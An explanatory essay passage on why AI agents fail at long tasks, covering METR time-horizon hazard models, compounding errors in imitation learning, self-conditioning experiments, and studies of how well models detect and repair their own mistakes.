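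People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern in METR's data. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that makes the gap look smaller than it is.) Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes. His other explanation was that the human figures combine people of different ability. On long tasks, most of the successes come from the most able people, so the average falls more slowly than any individual's success rate would.

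### A hazard that falls

Gus Hamilton then reanalyzed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard may change over time. With the 50% horizon written as before, it is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

The new parameter $k$ sets the shape of the curve. When $k = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as in Ord's half-life model. When $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for car parts that wear out. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a run has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

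Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model, which led Ord to change his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was convinced because every model deviated in the same direction by a statistically significant amount. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Most models had a $k$ of about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the human value predicts a success rate of about 22% at 12 hours, which matches the figures above.

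Newer models did not have a noticeably different $k$ from older ones. Almost all the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task, which lengthens every horizon by the same factor. That would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace. On this evidence, the ratio between the length of task agents can complete half the time and the length they can complete almost always has not shrunk.

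For a given 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The next table shows this for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last row uses METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, which is about the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
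| Weibull, like most models ($k = 0.6$) | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, like people ($k = 0.37$) | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |
| METR's curve ($\beta = 1$) | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |

The 99% figures use the ratio $\ln 0.99 / \ln 0.5$, which is 0.0145. With a constant hazard, the horizon is 0.0145 times 600 minutes, or just under 9 minutes. With a Weibull curve, the multiplier is 0.0145 raised to the power $1/k$. For $k = 0.6$ this is 0.00086, so the horizon is 0.00086 times 600 minutes, or 31 seconds.

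These are very different agents in practice. Someone could give the first one a nine-minute job without checking the result, and would have to check almost everything the second one did. The difference affects forecasts too. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon under constant hazard, by Ord's estimate. With $k = 0.6$ the same calculation gives about six years. (Horizons have grown faster in recent years, which would shorten both delays.)

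The row for people gives a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is surely too short for a skilled person. METR's analysis mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. If some failures are lapses that can happen in a task of any length, a 99% horizon may be close to zero and not mean very much.

### Why the data can't settle the extremes

Ord warned against relying on any of the 99% figures. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data. He thought it mattered more that nobody knows which curve is right, which makes 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

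METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on whether any tasks were broken. An agent with a 99% success rate fails once in a hundred attempts, so one faulty task in a hundred would be enough to hide the difference between that agent and a perfect one. The collection METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks of all lengths, and few of them are long. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

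Results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which could only improve its record, its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. In the real data, the model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and METR's curve has trouble fitting those failures unless it slopes gently everywhere. A gentle slope predicts more success on long tasks than a steep one does, so the 50% horizon fell when removing the failures allowed a steeper curve.

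METR also compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by leaving out one group of related tasks at a time and predicting the results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. Several other methods, including the Weibull, did about as well as the standard one. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods disagreed by a factor of about 1.5 on the 50% horizon and about 2 on the 80% horizon. These differences are modest because there is plenty of data in the middle of the curve. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that uses a statistical model from educational testing, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

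Errors in the task lengths may also distort the shape. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks labeled as one hour long therefore take three hours, and others take 20 minutes. These errors make the curve of success against length look flatter, as a lower $k$ would, and could explain some of the gap between 0.6 and 1.

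### Easy tasks and impossible tasks

The hazard rate may fall because agents become more dependable as they work through a task. It may also fall without any such improvement if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, a possibility Ord had already mentioned in 2025. Agents would tend to fail the harder tasks early, so the runs that remained would mostly be on easier ones.

Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each kind of task. During the first hour, 28% of all runs fail, mostly on the unsuitable tasks. After ten hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on suitable tasks, and about 7% of them fail in the next hour. The hourly failure rate has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, even though the agent has not improved at either kind of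 task.

Real agents face a more extreme mixture. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at how it did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This would have been extremely unlikely if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task. METR usually runs each task six times. The chance of six successes in a row would be 1 in 64, as would the chance of six failures, so about 97% of the tasks should have had mixed results. The 50% success rate therefore mainly describes the tasks as a group. Someone who knows which task GPT-5 is attempting can often predict the result much better than someone who knows only the task's length.

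The tasks that GPT-5 always failed don't fit the pattern of small random errors adding up. It probably lacked some knowledge or skill that those tasks required, or made the same mistake every time. Reducing random slips would not help much in these cases, because the agent needs to learn something. Compounding errors better explain the one-third of tasks with mixed results, where the agent could evidently do the work, but not consistently.

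A mixture like this is enough to produce a $k$ below 1, so Hamilton's result doesn't rule out a constant hazard on each individual task. The mixture could also explain part of the difference between models and people, since the human figures combine people as well as tasks. These curves also don't show what happens during a run, because METR records whether a run passed but not when it went wrong, and the hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. If the tasks differed enough in difficulty, the overall curve could still show a falling hazard even if an agent's error rate rose during every run. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy step by step on a task where every step was equally hard, and found that it fell as the run went on.

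## Why mistakes lead to more mistakes

The agent in the Milford museum example carried one false figure forward. A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn to predict how a document continues, and documents with some errors tend to contain more. If six of the first twenty answers on a worksheet are wrong, later answers will probably include mistakes too.

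A mistake may also put an agent in a situation that its training examples don't cover. Robotics researchers had a mathematical theory of this problem by 2010.

### The cost of copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The simplest method, behavior cloning, turns each recorded moment into a separate exercise in predicting what the expert did next. Training a language model on human text is similar, with the writers as experts and the next token as the action. The records contain only situations the expert got into. Records of a good driver's laps, for example, include few cases of steering back from the edge of the track.

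Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps when someone tests it in the expert's own situations. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

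$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake. Until then, the learner is still in the expert's situations, so the chance that it departs from the expert at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the steps after that mistake. The assumptions don't limit how badly the learner does in unfamiliar situations, so it might go wrong at every remaining step, up to $T$ steps in all. Multiplying $T\epsilon$ by $T$ gives $T^2\epsilon$.

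In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the run's length, and this can happen even in a simple task. Suppose a learner has to write "left" and "right" alternately and looks only at the last word it wrote. If it slips and writes "left" twice, every later word is wrong until another slip restores the sequence. With a slip rate of $\epsilon$ per word, the chance that word $t$ is wrong is $\frac{1}{2}(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t)$, or about $\epsilon t$ when $\epsilon t$ is small, so a run of $T$ words has about $\epsilon T^2/2$ wrong words when $\epsilon T$ is small. At a slip rate of 0.1%, a 100-word run has 4.7 wrong words on average, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent, and a 200-word run has 17.7. About 90% of 100-word runs contain no slips, so the wrong words are concentrated in the other 10%.

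The slip rate never rises in this example, so inherited errors alone produce the square. Language models can inherit errors in the same way. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B process a long list of records and number each one. Around record 100, Serval raised the latest count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct last count, all 20 runs returned to the right numbers within one or two steps.

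### Practicing on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the records.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert marks what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
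4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats from the second item.

The learner now practices in the situations that its own behavior leads to. With enough rounds, the best version of the learner satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single learner of this kind could achieve over the situations met in all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even a perfect expert may be unable to complete the task. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow with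 $T^2$.

One test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. A learner that copied only the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that ended up against one often stayed stuck. DAgger's learner also got stuck in its early rounds, but it then received examples of how to get free.

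In a third test, closer to language, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because the guesses made up only a small part of the program's input. An agent's context, by contrast, can soon consist mostly of its own output and the results of its actions.

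DAgger needs an expert who can comment on every step, which would be very expensive for agents doing long tasks. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own runs, but it needs only a score. Sinha and colleagues mention a 2015 proposal to train language models with reinforcement learning so that they would correct their own earlier mistakes. The method was therefore available, in principle, long before AutoGPT.

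### When the square does not appear

Fourteen years after the original bound, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do much better than $T^2$. Their learner uses logarithmic loss, which penalizes it more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Language models train with this loss too. The result for the best case requires three other conditions:

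- The expert is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The learner is capable, in principle, of representing the expert's behavior exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so that practice at one step also helps with the others.

If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible behaviors after $n$ demonstrations, its expected shortfall is then at most on the order of

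$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. For a task that the learner simply passes or fails, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task drops out altogether. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly. The proof works because it considers whole runs instead of single steps. Under these conditions, the share of runs in which the learner ever departs from the expert depends on the number of demonstrations but not on the length of the task, and a departure can't cost more than $R$.

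The shortfall again grows with the square of the task length if the learner has to learn a separate behavior for every step. It can also do so if the expert is random, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. The first condition doesn't apply to language models, which share parameters across steps. But the people they imitate are random in the relevant sense, because the same opening paragraph can continue in many ways. A model also probably can't represent those people exactly, since writers know things that never appear in the text. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length. Simplified tests on text generation gave mostly similar but more complicated results.

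So neither theory implies that language models must be bad at long tasks. Foster and colleagues' bound concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs to stay on the expert's path, so researchers have to measure what a trained model does after leaving that path.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate execution, the ability to carry out a plan, from planning. So they gave the models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total, and reply with only the new total.

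All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. In separate tests, models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of a total.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so inheriting a wrong total could not by itself explain the decline. The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

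Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of a useful skill, since a model that is good at picking up patterns from examples will also pick up patterns of mistakes.

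By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning has trained these models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and this training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another possible explanation is that the scaffold deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn. Written reasoning alone did not prevent the problem in Gemma3 models, which followed an instruction to think step by step but were still more likely to err after earlier mistakes. But their old reasoning stayed in the context, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

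A further test measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Additions in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested managed no more than six. These are 2025 models, and the figures measure how long a model can keep going within one reply, not how well it resists mistakes in earlier turns.

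The task differs from real agent work in having only one correct plan, no choice of tools and no credit for fixing an earlier error. To check whether something similar happens in more realistic settings, the researchers read annotations of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a bad search might be copying its own mistake or might be unable to come up with a better search.

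### Disputes over thinking models

Work from 2026 supports the basic effect but casts doubt on the claim that thinking cures it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* describes a similar experiment with long factual answers. It reports that inserting errors into the earlier part of an answer did more harm than correcting errors did good, and that length had a separate effect, as in the running-sum test.

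In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on hard math, science, code and puzzle problems. They put one or two wrong solutions to the same problem in the prompt and told the model to check them before writing its own. On the math problems, most open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% on a 2024 math competition, though that set had only ten problems. GPT-5 did much better, with results on four sets of competition problems ranging from a gain of about one point to a loss of about six when given one wrong solution.

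Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made from scratch were.

The two results are compatible because the errors played different roles. In the running-sum test, the wrong answers were in earlier turns, and the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to them. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the wrong draft was about the problem the model had to solve, and the model had to read it closely. Agents face both cases, but an agent debugging its own code is probably closer to the second. But many of the drafts came from other models, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of errors in the context, regardless of which model made them.

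The effect of a mistake in an agent's transcript may depend a good deal on whether the agent would have made it itself. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested how a game-playing model responds when its transcript includes a failed move. If the model would never have chosen that move, seeing it in the transcript made the model more likely to choose it. If the move was one of the model's own likely mistakes, the model was less likely to repeat it when the failed attempt stayed in the transcript than when it was deleted, though keeping it didn't prevent repetition. Experiments that insert artificial errors, including the running-sum test, may therefore exaggerate how much an agent's own mistakes harm its later performance.

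In programming, however, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models often wrote almost the same program again after seeing their failed one, and that starting afresh worked better. The difference may be because a game offers only a few moves, so a model with no record of its failure is likely to repeat the failed move. There are many ways to write a program, so a fresh attempt is more likely to be different.

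*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) challenges the pessimism about long tasks more directly. A model carried out MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It kept the exact state throughout, with the help of written reasoning and of repeating individual operations and comparing the answers. This result is consistent with self-conditioning, which can't begin until there are mistakes in the context, and it suggests that preventing the first few mistakes also helps prevent later ones.

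### Mistakes outside the context

If errors in the history cause more errors, removing them should help. This works in the running-sum task because the mistakes exist only in the text. A real agent may also have changed a file or sent an email, and cleaning up its history won't undo that.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two. They saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong venue for a day of the week. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same point with different versions of the history. The measure was the share of the next few unfinished squares that they got right:

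| History | Next squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Original plus an irrelevant note | 51% |
| Original plus a note explaining the error | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two versions both included the correct value, so its presence doesn't explain the difference between them. A model has little reason to recheck a square described as finished. Part of the gap may also be due to the explanation coming in a user message, which models may give more weight than their own record.

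False records of this kind also arise without any editing. Of 1,074 runs that agents declared complete, 393 ended with a wrong value. In those 393 runs, the tool had confirmed that the value was entered, which did not mean it was correct.

### Rising errors within a run, falling hazard across tasks

Self-conditioning should make an agent more likely to fail as a run goes on. But in the previous section's analysis of METR's data, the hazard rate fell with task length. Hamilton (2026) raised the possibility that models become "intrinsically 'tougher' the longer they operate", which would be the opposite of self-conditioning.

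Both findings can be true. The previous section showed that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard fall. This can happen even if the hazard rises on every task. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin) describes the same effect in populations of people, animals and machines, where the members most at risk drop out first. *How pooling failure data may reverse increasing failure rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1995) proved that the failure rate of some mixtures eventually falls, even when each kind of item in the mixture wears out very quickly.

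An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half the tasks are hard for the agent, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 20 hours. Both kinds follow the Weibull curve from the previous section with $k = 1.5$, so the hazard rises over time within each. The table gives the share of surviving runs that fail in each hour.

| Hour | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
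|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 72% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 3 | 81% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 86% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.4% | 3% |

The first two columns of percentages rise from top to bottom, but the last one falls from 25% to 3%. By the fifth hour almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. (With only two kinds of task, the overall rate would eventually start to rise again. A wider range of difficulty would keep it falling for longer.)

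METR's tasks vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed, and the mix of task types changes with task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the types that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results.

The two measurements also define length differently. Sinha and colleagues counted turns within a run, all equally hard. METR compares whole tasks by how long they take people, and the steps of a real task vary in difficulty. If the riskiest decisions come early, such as working out what the user wants, the hazard could fall within a run even for an agent that conditions on its mistakes. Steps can also get harder as a run goes on. Serval's model had to recognize records it had already seen, and its error rate on this rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step in the second half of a 400-step run, partly because it had to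 remember records from much further back. Over the same runs, its counting stayed perfect as long as nobody interfered with it, and its errors on simple sums did not clearly rise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that self-conditioning does not shape METR's curve. METR's data covers early models that answered directly and recent thinking models that reason first. If self-conditioning had caused many of the earlier failures and thinking had eliminated it, $k$ should have dropped as thinking models arrived. Ord found little change. This evidence is weak because the estimates for individual models are noisy and differences between tasks could hide a change. A better test would use longer versions of one task, without making any step harder, and record when each run first goes wrong and whether the agent recovers.

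## Noticing and repairing a mistake

The formula $p^n$ describes an agent that never repairs anything. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, and the share they repair affects how long a task they can finish. A repair has four parts, and each needs something different:

1. Detecting that something is wrong requires a signal that differs between good and bad work, such as an error message, a failed test or two figures that disagree.
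2. Locating the mistake requires a record of the run that is detailed enough to trace the problem to the step that caused it.
3. Undoing the mistake, along with everything built on it, requires a saved copy of the earlier state or an action that reverses the damage.
4. Trying again requires the ability to do the step correctly, and some reason for the new attempt to differ from the old one.

The agent in the Milford museum example had a chance to notice its mistake when it read on the right museum's website that the museum had 6,000 yearly visitors, but it explained the figure away. To repair the mistake, it would have had to trace the 48,000 to its first search, which was hard because its note left out the web address, and then delete the note, the overcrowding calculation and the draft. It would also have needed a better query, because repeating the same search would have brought back the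 same wrong museum.

### How much repair is worth

Suppose an agent gets a share $e$ of its steps wrong, and successfully repairs a share $c$ of those errors before they do any harm. The rate of errors that survive is then $e(1-c)$. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate, so if $H_0$ is that length without repair, the length with repair is

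$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{e(1-c)} = \frac{H_0}{1-c}$$

Repairing half of all errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Repairing 90% multiplies it by 10, and repairing 99% multiplies it by 100. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repaired nine in ten of its errors, it could have the same chance on a task of about 690 steps.

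A high value of $c$ is hard to reach because all four parts have to work. If each part succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, $c$ is $0.9^4$, or 66%, and the agent can handle tasks about three times as long, rather than the ten times as long that a $c$ of 90% would allow. For $c$ to reach 90%, each part has to succeed more than 97% of the time.

Checking can also do harm. Let $f$ be the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and $h$ the chance that the agent responds to a false alarm by replacing a correct step with a wrong one. The rate of errors that remain is then

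$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)fh$$

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a check leads it to repair 90% of those errors but raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps. If the agent spoils the step in a fifth of the false alarms, its final error rate is 0.1% + 0.99%, or 1.09%, which is slightly worse than with no check. The agent takes 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. The problem grows as agents improve, because an agent with a tenth as many errors can tolerate only about a tenth as many harmful false alarms.

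Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. If a share $q$ of errors is irreversible, $c$ can't exceed $1-q$, and repair can't lengthen the tasks an agent can complete by more than a factor of $1/q$. If one error in 20 is irreversible, the limit is a factor of 20, however good the agent is at noticing its mistakes. To get past that limit, the agent has to check such actions before it takes them, without an error message to guide it. Sinha and colleagues call self-correction promising for long tasks, but only where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

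### Asking a model to check itself

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could check its own work if prompted to. AutoGPT's prompt already included an instruction to criticize itself constantly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and reported any problems, then answered again with the review in its prompt. The process could repeat once. The tests included GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions.

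In one version of the experiment, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process as soon as they matched. Scores rose, and GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But the program detected the mistakes for the model, and it never marked a correct answer wrong. Each question also has only five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would have raised the score to about 88% after two more attempts.

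When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, most scores fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

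GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often sound relevant, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them. The results also depended on how the request was worded, but even the best of three prompts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K score slightly, from 91.5% to 91.0%.

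Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier papers had reported success. Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures, had relied on knowing which answers were wrong. Studies of debates among several copies of a model had not compared debate with a simple majority vote over the same number of answers, and the vote did better. Self-Refine, another method, had started from a weak prompt. In one of its writing tasks, the review prompt contained more informative instructions than the original request. With those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

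Models did better when the check brought in outside information. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had a model verify its answers with a search engine or by running code, and then rewrite them. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score, which gave credit for partly matching answers, rose by 7.7 points with Google and by 2.3 without it. The older text-davinci-003 gained 5.6 points with Google and about zero without it. Some of the benefit came simply from having the facts. On HotpotQA, a ReAct agent that searched while working out its answer scored 50.2, not far below CRITIC's 52.9.

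Running code helped less with math problems. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve GSM8K problems and got 72.5% right. After it reviewed the programs, its score rose to 77.0% without a code interpreter and 78.2% with one. The interpreter probably added little because a program that misreads the problem can still run without an error. When Gou and colleagues allowed the model to revise only the wrong answers, it reached 83.9%. The model could therefore fix more answers than it did, but it lacked a reliable way to tell which ones needed fixing.

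### Training models to correct themselves

Prompting didn't teach models to judge their own work, so researchers tried training them to do it. The obvious method is to collect examples in which a model corrects a wrong answer and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two reasons this works badly.

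Training a model on examples of corrections can fail to teach it to correct its own mistakes, for two reasons. First, the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, and the trained model makes different ones. In tests, the trained model got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its own. DAgger addresses this mismatch. Second, a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then changing little or nothing, without learning to correct mistakes.

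The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. It first trains the model to improve its second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. At test time, the model gets no hint about whether its first answer was right.

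On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were as follows:

| Share of all problems | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Right on the second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answer fixed | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answer spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |

After training, the second attempt raised the score by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Nearly all of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, which by the formula above would lengthen the tasks it could complete by only about a sixth. The method did more in programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. That model fixed about a third of its failed programs without seeing the tests used to grade them, and its score rose from 52.4%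 to 64.6%.

The reasoning models that followed, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are also trained with reinforcement learning, often using a program that scores only the final answer, so they can learn to backtrack without anyone grading individual steps. Such habits are now common. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched for phrases like "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% or 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

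A phrase like that doesn't show that the model found anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did on math problems after first writing down a possible answer. The models spent 17% to 48% of their tokens on this further reasoning. It left the answer unchanged more than 90% of the time, and usually turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. Overall, it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked easy problems more than hard ones.

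These figures understate how much reasoning models correct themselves, because the study counted only what happened after a complete answer. A model that fixes a slip before reaching an answer would count as getting it right the first time. Another experiment suggests that these earlier corrections matter. When Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples containing more rechecking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. The models hardly got better at overturning an answer once they had reached it.

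Models may struggle to correct mistakes partly because of how they treat their own words. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the claim in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. This repetition usually made the model much more likely to point out the error. When the claim was repeated as a memory, the rate on math problems rose from zero to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.

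The models could therefore recognize these errors, which is evidence against the idea that they can't correct themselves. But the experimenters knew which claim was false and put a copy of it in front of the model, so they had already located the error, which is often the hard part. Chen and colleagues cite Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that models could repair an error when told where it was but couldn't find it themselves. The new labels also did little to improve final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the false claim. An agent that works around a false note without mentioning it leaves the note in its records, where it may cause problems later.

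### How often agents recover during a run

A model revising its answer to a math problem has little new information to react to, but an agent gets some after every action. If it clicks the wrong button, the next screenshot will usually look wrong. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads agents to recover from a mistake, using 1,259 existing runs in which agents operated desktop programs or websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

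The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help. Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though one recovery took 78. Noticing an error typically took about one step. In 172 cases the agent recovered without any sign that it had noticed the error, for example by leaving a loop once it used information it already had.

| Agent | Tasks | Errors recovered |
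|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

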